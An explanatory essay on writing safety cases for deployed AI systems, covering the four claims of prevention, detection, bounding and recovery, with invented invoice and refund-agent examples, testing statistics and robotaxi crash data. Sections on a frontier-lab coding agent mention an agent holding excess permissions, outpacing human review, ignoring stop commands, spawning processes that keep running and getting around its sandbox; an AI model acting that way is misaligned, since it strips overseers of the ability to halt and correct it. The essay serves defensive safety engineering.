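# Prevention, detection, bounding and recovery in safety cases for deployed AI systems

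## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and since 2024 researchers and AI developers have been drafting them for AI systems. Usually the developer or operator writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and someone with authority, such as a regulator or a company's board, decides whether the system may go into service.

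*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A safety case has to show that the risk is low enough, so a developer who has run every recommended test still has to explain why passing those tests means that it is. Until that argument is convincing, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe.

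### The parts, on a small example

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that people can trust, such as test results, operating logs or an expert's signed review. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge between the two.

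Suppose that a small firm lets an AI agent read its suppliers' invoices and schedule the payments, about 500 a month. (The firm and its figures are invented.) Its safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: for suppliers on the firm's approved list, no more than one wrong payment per 10,000 invoices leaves the bank.
  - Sub-claim A: the agent schedules a wrong payment for at most one invoice in 1,000.
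    - Evidence: a trial on 8,000 old invoices, with 2 wrong payments; a comparison of those invoices with the ones that arrive now.
  - Sub-claim B: the clerk who reviews scheduled payments stops at least nine in ten of the wrong ones.
    - Evidence: a drill in which the firm planted 100 wrong payments and the clerk stopped 97; bank settings that hold every payment for a day.

The argument multiplies one in 1,000 by one in ten to get one in 10,000. This is valid only if the clerk catches the agent's real errors as readily as the planted ones. A forged invoice with the right logo and the wrong account number could get past both the agent and the clerk, and neither the trial nor the drill would have revealed the problem. The evidence looks sound, and the gap in the reasoning becomes visible only when somebody writes the reasoning down. Drafters sometimes fail to do this. In *Clear, Compelling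 Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published AI template that supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two.

Harm is injury, loss or damage to people, property or institutions; in this example, the firm loses money. A hazard is a state or action of the system that can lead to harm, such as the agent accepting whatever bank details appear on an invoice. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as the agent scheduling a payment to a forger's account. If the clerk then stops the payment, the hazardous event has occurred without causing harm. Feakins and colleagues use the standard definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

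No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. British safety law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator may stop when the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The remaining risk has an owner, who either accepts it or pays for more safeguards. A safeguard is any technical or human measure that the safety case relies on to reduce harm.

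Others set a numerical limit. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the system's approval period, where a catastrophe means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If the approval lasts a year, these limits differ by a factor of ten thousand for disasters of roughly the same size. Both figures are only examples, but the gap shows how much the meaning of "acceptable" depends on choice. The invoice firm can probably accept one wrong payment every twenty months, but a hospital pharmacy might well refuse the same rate of wrong doses.

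### From reactors to language models

Safety cases developed in Britain, mostly after accidents. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first nuclear installations act and its nuclear inspectorate. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to the nuclear industry in 1965. The UK Parliament passed the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* that year, but the date is less exact for the safety case itself. The Act consolidated earlier law, including the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, which already dealt with site licensing, and the duty to produce a safety case is in a standard condition of the licence, as Wilkinson (2002) explained in *Safety Cases*.

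Other industries followed over the next decades. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso disaster in Italy came two years later. From 1984, British manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major hazards. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The Ministry of Defence made them an essential part of buying equipment in 1996, and the railways took them up as well. Healthcare came late to safety cases, and in 2016 Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* They concluded that hospitals would do best to use safety cases to lay out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable.

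Safety cases spread because governments changed how they wrote safety rules. Wilkinson quotes a 1965 rule that forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. An inspector can easily check a prescriptive rule like this. Such rules are much harder to write for a plant that its operator understands better than any regulator does, so regulators increasingly set the goal and left the operator to show how it would meet it.

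Preparing a safety case honestly can uncover problems. Wilkinson describes an oil platform whose operator, while preparing its case, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on the repair. But a badly prepared case can be worse than none. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described in detail in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The manufacturers wrote it without the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft, 40% of the risks in it remained open or badly mitigated, and it did not address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes. Haddon-Cave agreed with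 two York engineers that safety case writers should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents overall, though most practitioners believe that they work.

The early AI papers borrowed the method for the largest risks. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues asked how a developer could show that its AI systems would not cause a catastrophe. In their procedure the developer describes everything it plans to deploy, including the people and the ordinary software; names the outcomes that must not occur; defends its assumptions about the setting; and divides the whole into subsystems. Then it estimates whether any subsystem could cause one of those outcomes alone, and whether several could do so together. For these estimates they distinguished four types of argument:

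- Inability: the system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone might cause it, turns those plans into test tasks, and shows that the model fails the tasks even after training on them.
- Control: the system might cause the outcome if nothing restrained it, but the safeguards around it hold, even when users and model pursue the best strategy open to them.
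- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the outcome and will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of tests and will go on doing so in use.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as reliable as human experts judge the system to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models grew stronger. They acknowledged that the inability argument requires the red team to be roughly as inventive as everyone who will later use the model, but that the team is unlikely to find the best supporting software that users will build around the model.

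Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues still relied on inability when they sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. They argued that the model lacked the capabilities for serious harm, but said they were not claiming that such a case would be sufficient. In the same year, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research area, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment (roughly what Clymer and colleagues called trustworthiness), but notes that safety engineers ordinarily list the hazards first and build the argument on that list.

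A group at the University of York came from that engineering tradition. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start from the whole system in its surroundings and treat the model as one part of it. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* explains that BIG stands for balanced, because safety is considered alongside other ethical issues; integrated, because one argument covers both the social and technical sides; and grounded, because the method builds on established practice in safety-critical industries. The argument combines three earlier York methods for ethical principles, autonomous systems in complex environments, and machine-learning components, respectively.

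The four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues list all lead to the conclusion that the unacceptable outcome will not occur. They treat monitoring as one means of stopping the catastrophe. This approach is reasonable for a weapon of mass destruction but too narrow for the invoice agent, which will certainly make a wrong payment sooner or later. Its owner also needs to know how soon anyone would notice, how much money the firm could lose, and whether the firm could get it back.

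### What changes once a system is in use

Traditional safety cases rely on considerable stability. In the older pattern Lee and colleagues describe, engineers build to a specification, the same inputs produce the same outputs, and once the system has passed, its justification stays largely the same until the next design change. A deployed AI system offers much less of this stability.

A year after the invoice firm's trial, a new supplier sends photographs of handwritten bills, so the inputs have changed. The clerk who did well in the drill has left, and her successor approves payments in batches. The vendor has replaced the model behind the agent, and the firm cannot freeze the version it tested. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models that other companies maintain and may change without notice. Somebody has connected the agent to the company's email, so strangers'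 messages can now reach it. Fraudsters have learned that software reads the invoices and have begun to tailor their invoices to it. The record of the 8,000-invoice trial is still accurate, but it describes a system that the firm no longer runs.

Clymer and colleagues call such a difference between the test environment and the real one distribution shift. In one of their examples, the public as a whole may put far more effort than the evaluators did into finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its own rules. The researchers treat rare inputs with catastrophic effects as a separate problem, which arises even without a shift. If one input in a million triggers a dangerous failure, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it, but a service that handles a million requests a day will receive it about once a day.

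Developers can allow for some of this in advance. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the case includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and another for extra training. Once the system exceeds either margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. Nuclear operators face a similar duty. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), calls for a valid case at every stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning, and for periodic review. It also says the case should identify the operating limits, surveillance and maintenance on which safety depends. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases have concentrated on release and neglected the rest of the system's life.

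Reviews and margins help only with changes that somebody foresaw or has already noticed. Between the day when the vendor swaps the model and the day when the firm repeats its trial, the agent goes on paying invoices, and the tests before release cover only part of the risk. For the remainder, the safety case has to include claims about the system in operation. There are four:

- Prevention: the hazardous event happens no more often than a stated rate under stated conditions.
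- Detection: when the hazardous event happens, a person or program notices it, and effective action follows within a stated time.
- Bounding: total harm over a stated period cannot exceed a stated amount.
- Recovery: after a failure, the operator can restore a stated function or state within a stated time and to a stated degree.

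## How the four claims differ

Each of the four claims concerns a different quantity, and drafters can easily measure one and then use the result as if they had measured another.

### What each claim measures

Take a shop whose AI agent decides on refunds around the clock, about 10,000 decisions a day. Each wrong refund costs the shop £200. (The shop and all its figures are invented.)

A prevention claim for this agent might be that, for orders from the past year under the current refund policy, at most one decision in 1,000 is a wrong refund. The claim is too vague to check unless it specifies an event, a rate and a set of conditions. One in 1,000 decisions is a different rate from one in 1,000 customers. Because the claim concerns a rate, a single wrong refund does not refute it, and the shop should expect about ten every day.

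A detection claim assumes that the event has happened. It gives the share of the agent's wrong refund decisions that a person or program stops in time. Computer engineers call this quantity coverage, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines as the probability that a safeguard works, given that the fault or error has occurred. A detection claim adds a deadline, since the same monitor might catch half of all wrong refunds within a minute and nearly all of them by the end of the month. Response time is measured from the event. If the agent goes wrong at 9:00, an alert sounds at 10:10 and an engineer switches the agent off at 11:00, the response time is two hours, even if the engineer counts only the fifty minutes since the alert.

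Satisfying the claim takes more than noticing the event. *Sound Barriers Management in Process Safety* (Fiorentini and Marmo, 2018) summarises guidelines for chemical plants in which an active safeguard has to detect, decide and act. "Fire and gas detection" is not a valid safeguard under that test, because the description leaves open who decides and what they do. An audit also fails the test. In the shop, so would a dashboard that turns red when nobody is in the office to see it.

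A bounding claim gives the largest total harm that can occur in a period, for example that the agent's refunds cannot cost the shop more than £20,000 in any hour. A single hour at £20,200 would refute this claim, but a year of quiet hours is only weak evidence for it. The claim has to hold even when the agent gets every decision wrong, so the limit must operate outside the model, for instance in the payment system. The possible loss also depends on how the period is defined. If the payment system resets its counter on the hour, a failure from 9:30 to 11:30 falls in three clock hours and can cost £60,000. If it counts over a rolling sixty minutes, the same failure can cost at most £40,000.

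A recovery claim specifies what the operator can restore, how much of it, and by when. The shop might claim that it can reinstall yesterday's version of the agent within 15 minutes, and that it can reclaim 70% of wrongly refunded money within 60 days. These claims need separate evidence because reinstalling the agent doesn't recover any money.

Suppose the shop now runs four tests:

- It replays 100,000 old requests and finds 100 wrong refunds. This supports the rate of one in 1,000, but staff who already know the right answers learn nothing about how soon they would notice a mistake in live use.
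- It plants 500 wrong refunds among the real ones, and its automatic check stops 400. This supports a coverage of 80%. The shop chose how many to plant, so the test gives no information about how often the agent errs by itself.
- It tries to push £25,000 of test refunds through in an hour, and the payment system refuses the last £5,000. The result would be the same for a good agent and a terrible one.
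- It writes to customers who received wrong refunds last year and gets 70% of the money back. The 70% is a share of the mistakes that the shop knew about. It cannot reclaim a refund that nobody has recognised as wrong.

### One bad update

On an ordinary day the agent decides on ten wrong refunds, worth £2,000 in total. The automatic check compares each decision with the shop's refund policy before the shop pays, and stops 80% of the wrong ones. The other two cost £400 a day, or £146,000 a year, which the managers may well accept in exchange for answering customers quickly.

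Then a software update replaces the refund policy with a faulty one, and every decision becomes a wrong refund. The check uses the same faulty policy, so it passes them all. Each hour, the agent makes about 417 decisions and loses more than £83,000. When somebody stops it after two hours, the loss is about £167,000, more than ordinary mistakes cost in a year.

The shop's earlier tests were accurate, but its prevention claim applied only to an agent working from the correct policy, and after the update the agent no longer was. The 80% figure came from planted errors that contradicted the policy, whereas the new errors agreed with it. Avižienis and colleagues write that a safeguard may fall short either because its builders made mistakes in it or because the actual faults differ from the ones they assumed. The refund check fails for the second reason, so planting more errors of the old kind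 would not have exposed the weakness.

A yearly average would hide most of the damage. The incident adds 833 wrong refunds to the 3,650 that the shop would expect in a year of 3.65 million decisions, so the agent's error rate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. A manager who watched only that rate might conclude that the prevention claim had nearly held.

With its cap of £20,000 an hour, the shop's agent reaches the limit in less than 15 minutes, and the payment system rejects all further payments for the rest of the hour. Two hours therefore cost the shop £40,000. The agent's decisions are as bad as before, but fewer of them result in payments.

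The £40,000 figure depends on both the cap of £20,000 an hour and a response time of two hours. If the update went live at nine on a Friday evening and nobody looked until nine on Monday morning, the same cap would allow losses of £1.2 million. A shop that wants to limit its weekend losses whether or not anybody is watching needs a cap on the whole weekend.

Finally the shop reclaims 70% of the £40,000, which leaves it £12,000 out of pocket. The £12,000 is less certain than the £40,000, because the payment system enforces the cap, while the 70% depends on how customers respond to the letter. Recovery also takes 60 days, during which the shop is short of the full £40,000. If the shop told its bank that a two-hour failure "cannot cost more than £12,000", it would be presenting a forecast as a limit. A bounding claim should therefore state whether its limit applies before or after recovery.

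### Older ways of dividing safeguards

Engineers have sorted safeguards into similar groups for decades. The simplest division is between safeguards that act before an unwanted event and those that act after it. In a bow-tie diagram, which Fiorentini and Marmo trace to the oil and gas industry, the analyst writes the unwanted event (the "top event") in the middle. Threats that could cause it go on the left, with preventive barriers between them and the event. Consequences go on the right, with mitigative barriers between the event and them. Early users often drew bow-ties for safety cases. For the refund shop, the top event might be a wrong refund leaving the account, and the threats might include a bad update and a forged receipt.

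Nuclear engineers use a longer sequence called defence in depth, in which each level of protection comes into play when the one before it fails. In the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels:

1. prevent abnormal operation and failures;
2. control abnormal operation and detect failures;
3. control the accidents that the designers planned for;
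4. control severe conditions and limit the consequences of a severe accident;
5. reduce the radiological harm from a large release, through emergency response outside the plant.

Early versions of the scheme had three levels, and engineers added more as they learned from experience, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five.

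In computing, Avižienis and colleagues divide the means of making a system dependable into four activities: preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them, and forecasting how many remain and what they are likely to do. Fault tolerance means avoiding failure despite a fault, usually by detecting the error it causes and recovering from it.

The closest relative of the four claims comes from cybersecurity. In its Cybersecurity Framework, NIST (2024), the US standards institute, groups the results that an organisation should aim for under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. It intends them for all the information technology that an organisation uses, including AI systems. Govern and Identify concern policy and knowledge of the risks. The other four correspond roughly to the claims:

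| Division | Prevention | Detection | Bounding | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nuclear levels (IAEA) | Level 1 | Mainly level 2 | Levels 3 to 5, as limits on an accident and its effects | Return to normal operation, within level 2 |
| Bow-tie (Fiorentini and Marmo) | Barriers left of the top event | The detecting part of an active barrier, on either side | Barriers right of the top event | Barriers right of the top event |
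| Means of dependability (Avižienis and colleagues) | Fault prevention and removal | Error detection, within fault tolerance | No heading of its own | System recovery, within fault tolerance; repair |
| Cybersecurity functions (NIST) | Protect | Detect and Respond | Parts of Protect and Respond | Recover |

The nuclear levels and the NIST functions match the four claims only roughly. The nuclear levels are ordered by the severity of the situation, so an engineer at level 3 or 4 also has to detect what is happening and act on it. NIST separates Detect from Respond, which is useful to a company deciding whether its analysts or its repair crew need more staff. A detection claim covers both, because an alarm reduces harm only if it leads to a response.

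"Recovery" also means different things in different fields. Avižienis and colleagues use it to mean removing errors and faults from a computer system, for instance by rollback. When the refund shop reinstalls its old policy, it has recovered in this sense, although £40,000 is still missing. NIST defines Recover more broadly, as restoring the assets and operations that an incident affected. Readers will not know whether a recovery claim covers the software or the money unless the drafter specifies it.

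Bounding has the least precedent of the four claims. All the older divisions include measures that contain or reduce the consequences of a failure, but reducing consequences does not set a maximum on them. The best precedent is the reactor containment building, for which the IAEA's advisers describe strict design limits on leakage at a specified pressure. Such a limit has the form of a bounding claim, including the condition under which it holds, which is that the pressure does not exceed the specified level.

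The nuclear advisers gave prevention the first priority. They argued that measures that keep a plant in its normal state tend to be more effective and more predictable than measures that deal with the aftermath, because a plant generally performs worse once it has left that state. Among AI safeguards, this argument fits the refund check, which stopped working when the shop needed it most, but not the cap. A payment system can enforce a £20,000 limit whatever condition the agent is in, and its behaviour during the bad update is much easier to predict than the agent's. In later advice on small modular reactors, the IAEA's advisers called for a focus on improving mitigation as well as prevention.

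None of the divisions compared here uses exactly these four claims. The four claims combine the split between before and after from the bow-tie, coverage from computing, the limit from containment, and restoration from cybersecurity. Each claim also requires a number, which NIST's functions do not. Bow-ties have no settled standard. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) jointly with the Energy Institute in its "concept book" series, which covers techniques that are not yet accepted standard practice or on which the industry has not reached consensus.

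In recent work on AI safety cases, Lee and colleagues distinguish assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based claims, and expect real cases to mix them. These types describe the form of a claim, so a drafter could use them alongside the four quantities.

### Constraints in three forms

A different method, from systems engineering, leads to something close to the four claims. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* to analyse a coding agent that works inside a company developing frontier AI. By loss of control they mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based the analysis on a typical company, assembled from published safety policies, system cards, regulations and research, rather than on a named one.

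One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the losses that the company wants to avoid and works back to the states of the system that could lead to them. The analyst then turns each hazardous state around to get a constraint. If the hazard is that the agent has more permissions than its task requires, the constraint is that it must not have them. Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards and wrote three constraints for each:

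- Avoid the state. The company must restrict the agent's permissions to the minimum for its current task and manage them throughout.
- If the system enters the state, detect this and return to safety. The company must notice the excess permissions and revoke them before the agent can use them.
- If losses have followed, repair them. The company must find out what the agent did, take back its excess permissions, revoke any credentials it derived from them, remove accounts it created and restore the settings it changed.

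The method formally includes only the first two forms, and the researchers describe the third as informal. This is unfortunate for anyone writing a safety case, because most of the work is in the third form. A company may believe an incident is over because it has revoked the agent's permissions, even though an account the agent opened last week still works.

The three forms resemble prevention, detection and recovery. Bounding has no form of its own, but limits appear among the responses to a detected problem. For example, one of the eight hazards is that the agent acts faster than anyone can detect a problem and intervene. The constraint requires the company to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up, but only once the company has noticed the gap. Bounding deserves a separate claim because a limit such as the refund shop's cap is always in force, even when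 nobody has noticed a problem.

Response time is a practical worry at the company that the researchers describe. Where the sources give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, and some of the agent's sessions last for hours or a whole day. If the agent does something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, the response comes about eight and a half hours later unless another safeguard intervenes sooner. The 30-minute review delay therefore greatly understates how long a harmful action can go unaddressed.

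None of the 24 constraints gives a rate, a deadline in minutes or a sum of money, so a safety case would have to add numbers before anyone could test them. For example, "The company must revoke excess permissions before the agent uses them" might become a claim that the company does so in 99 of 100 trials. The researchers acknowledged that they had no operational data and did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice. Their constraints are a useful list of things to claim, but they are not evidence for any of the claims.

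### When the label depends on the event

The top claim in the invoice firm's safety case is a prevention claim, where the event is a wrong payment leaving the bank. The sub-claim about the clerk is a detection claim, where the event is the agent scheduling that payment. The clerk's work counts as prevention under the first claim and detection under the second, even though she does the same thing in both.

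In nuclear safety, too, whether a measure counts as preventive depends on the reference point. Accident management covers emergency actions in the plant, such as feeding in fresh water from any available source after normal cooling is lost. The IAEA's advisers class some of these measures as preventive and others as mitigatory relative to core damage, but they call the measures essentially preventive relative to emergency response outside the plant. Avižienis and colleagues found that classification also depends on the system's boundary. A technician who repairs a computer performs maintenance on it from outside, but if the analyst treats the technician as part of a larger system, the repair is part of that system's fault tolerance.

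So the drafter has to name the event first and keep to it. Fiorentini and Marmo give the same advice for bow-tie diagrams, where both halves depend on the top event. In their examples, "gasoline escape from tank" is a better top event than "overflow", and "corrosion" is a poor one because it is a cause. They also warn against listing a failed barrier as a threat, since this hides the question of why it failed. In the refund shop, the explanation for a wrong refund is the bad update together with the reason the check missed it, not just that the check missed it.

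Four common safeguards show how far the label can move.

An output filter can count as either detection or prevention, depending on how the event is defined. Suppose the refund agent also writes to customers, and a filter checks its messages and blocks some of them. If the event is the model writing an abusive message, the filter detects it and acts within a fraction of a second, but if the event is a customer reading the message, the filter prevents it. Either description is acceptable, but using both can lead to the serious error of counting one safeguard twice. For example, the refund check reduces wrong refunds from ten a day to two. A drafter who then claimed that the check detects 80% of those two would arrive at 0.4 a day, when the true figure is still two.

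Human approval can support detection, prevention and bounding claims. When an employee refuses a wrong refund proposed by an agent, she detects the wrong proposal and prevents the payment, so the type of claim depends on which event it concerns. Her pace can also support a bounding claim. If she can approve at most 40 refunds of £200 an hour, the company can lose at most £8,000 an hour, even if she approves everything without reading it. These claims cover only actions that need her approval. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a person usually has to approve commands that are not on a permitted list, but commands on the list run without approval, so approval supports no claim about them. The researchers also point out that the person reviewing the agent's code reads the agent's explanation alongside it and tends to confirm the explanation rather than judge the code independently.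 This weakens detection, and therefore prevention, but it would not change a limit based on the reviewer's pace.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the company's systems. If the event is the agent deleting the customer database, and the database is outside the sandbox, the sandbox prevents it. If the event is the agent running a destructive command, the sandbox does not stop the command but confines the damage to what is inside. To make this a bounding claim, the drafter has to state what is inside and what it is worth. If the company can also rebuild the sandbox from a clean copy in ten minutes, it has part of a recovery claim.

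A bounding claim that something "cannot" happen depends on the sandbox containing the model. In the published material from which Carlucci and colleagues built their example, developers treat a model getting around its sandbox as a documented kind of event and a known limitation. The bounding claim must therefore rest on a prevention claim about escapes, with its own rate.

An automatic stop switches the agent off when a measurement crosses a threshold. Fiorentini and Marmo give automatic shutdown as the typical barrier in which technology detects, decides and acts. If the event is the agent beginning to issue wrong refunds, the stop supports a detection claim. It can also support a bounding claim, but the bound is higher than the threshold. A payment system capped at £20,000 blocks the refund that would cross that limit, whereas an automatic stop set at £20,000 only starts to shut the agent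 down once the total reaches it. If the shutdown takes five minutes, the agent pays out almost £7,000 more during the bad update, which makes the bound about £27,000.

Even this figure assumes that the stop works. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways a stop command can fail even when issuing it was the right decision. The shutdown may depend on the program's cooperation, and the program may not respond. The program may have started other programs that keep running. Other automated systems may already have picked up its harmful output. The stop can also cause harm if it comes after the agent has deleted the old records but before it has written the new ones. For that event, the stop belongs among the threats, and the shop needs a recovery claim for the records.

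## The claim that harm is prevented

The obvious way to support a prevention claim is to test the system many times and count the failures. Getting from that count to the claim takes four premises. For the refund shop, which claims that at most one decision in 1,000 is a wrong refund, they are:

1. The shop knows the hazards, so its tests can reveal the failures that matter.
2. The tests resemble the operating conditions.
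3. The failure rate in the tests is low enough.
4. The agent now making the decisions is the one that the shop tested.

The third premise includes a number and tends to get the most attention, but a mistake in any other premise can make that number irrelevant.

### Hazards, conditions and versions

Testers find the failures they check for. If the shop's staff compare only the amount of each test refund with the correct amount, an agent that sends the right sum to the wrong customer gets a perfect score, and another 100,000 tests of the same kind won't change that. The shop can address this by defining the failure by its outcome. "Money reaches someone who is not entitled to it" covers failures whose causes nobody has thought of, and an accountant can recognise them by checking where the money went. This works well for refunds, but much less well for an agent with access to a company's code,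 email and servers, because nobody can list all the outcomes worth checking for, and some might take months to show up.

The second premise can fail even if every kind of request in the tests also occurs in real life. Suppose the agent gets one in 5,000 ordinary requests wrong, but one in 50 when the customer says the parcel never arrived. If 1% of the test requests concern missing parcels, the overall error rate is about one in 2,500, well within the claim. If that share rises to 10% after Christmas, the error rate rises to about one in 460, although the agent is no worse at either kind of request.

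The shop can deal with this by measuring the rate for each kind of request and recalculating the total whenever the mix changes. It can also run the agent in shadow mode, where the agent proposes a decision on every live request but staff still make the real ones. Shadow mode gets the mix right automatically, but it doesn't reproduce how people react to the agent, since fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that can't yet pay them.

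Strictly speaking, the fourth premise fails whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, so a shop whose vendor updates the model every month would have to repeat its tests every month. Engineers often reply that most changes are small and that a shorter set of repeat tests will catch anything serious. This is reasonable when they can trace what a change affects, but it is harder to defend for a language model, because nobody can tell from an update which decisions will change. Even a change that leaves the model alone can be serious, as with the shop's bad update, which changed only the refund policy.

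### How low a rate testing can show

Suppose the shop runs n tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate, p, might still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

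p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such test runs would have turned up a failure. For the refund agent, at 10,000 decisions a day, it works out like this:

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
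| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 100 days |

So the shop can run 3,000 tests without a mistake and still make ten wrong refunds a day. The true number may well be lower, but the tests don't show that it is. To reach the last row by checking live decisions, the shop would need 300 days without a failure.

Failures during the tests raise the upper limit. One failure in n tests gives a limit of about 4.7/n, and two give about 6.3/n. The invoice firm had 2 wrong payments in 8,000, which gives an upper limit of about one in 1,270, so its trial does support the sub-claim of one in 1,000. The refund shop had 100 wrong refunds in 100,000 requests. Its best estimate is exactly one in 1,000, but its upper limit is nearly 1.2 in 1,000, which is slightly too high to support the same rate.

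The rule is also easy to misapply. If the shop produces its 3,000 tests by rewording each of 30 requests a hundred times, and the wording rarely affects the decision, it has closer to 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is about one in ten.

A few tens of thousands of tests may be enough for a shop. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered the much harder requirement that software flying a passenger aircraft should fail catastrophically at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running side by side.

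They also asked what a clean record implies about the future. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then sees the system run for t hours without failing, should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving the next s hours. A clean record therefore gives only an even chance of another clean stretch of the same length. For the refund agent, 3,000 clean tests give an even chance that the shop's next 3,000 decisions, which take just over seven hours, will also be clean.

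Any greater confidence than this has to come from evidence other than the test record. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources, including experience with similar products, redundant components and mathematical proof, and concluded that none of them could support a claimed failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. An aircraft's software may therefore be that reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

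Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no deadlier, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale. Developers would therefore have to get the miles from the public's use of the cars.

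### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost exactly that far. In an update of 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) extended its comparison with human drivers to the end of June, by which time its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its figures count every crash of the given kind, whoever was at fault:

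| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The difference is too large to be luck, even for the rarest outcome. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is just under 8.

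The meaning of these figures depends on the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% nationally that drivers don't report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would be smaller but still about 74%.

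Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American motor insurers fund, have independently checked part of this. They went through the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their mileage.

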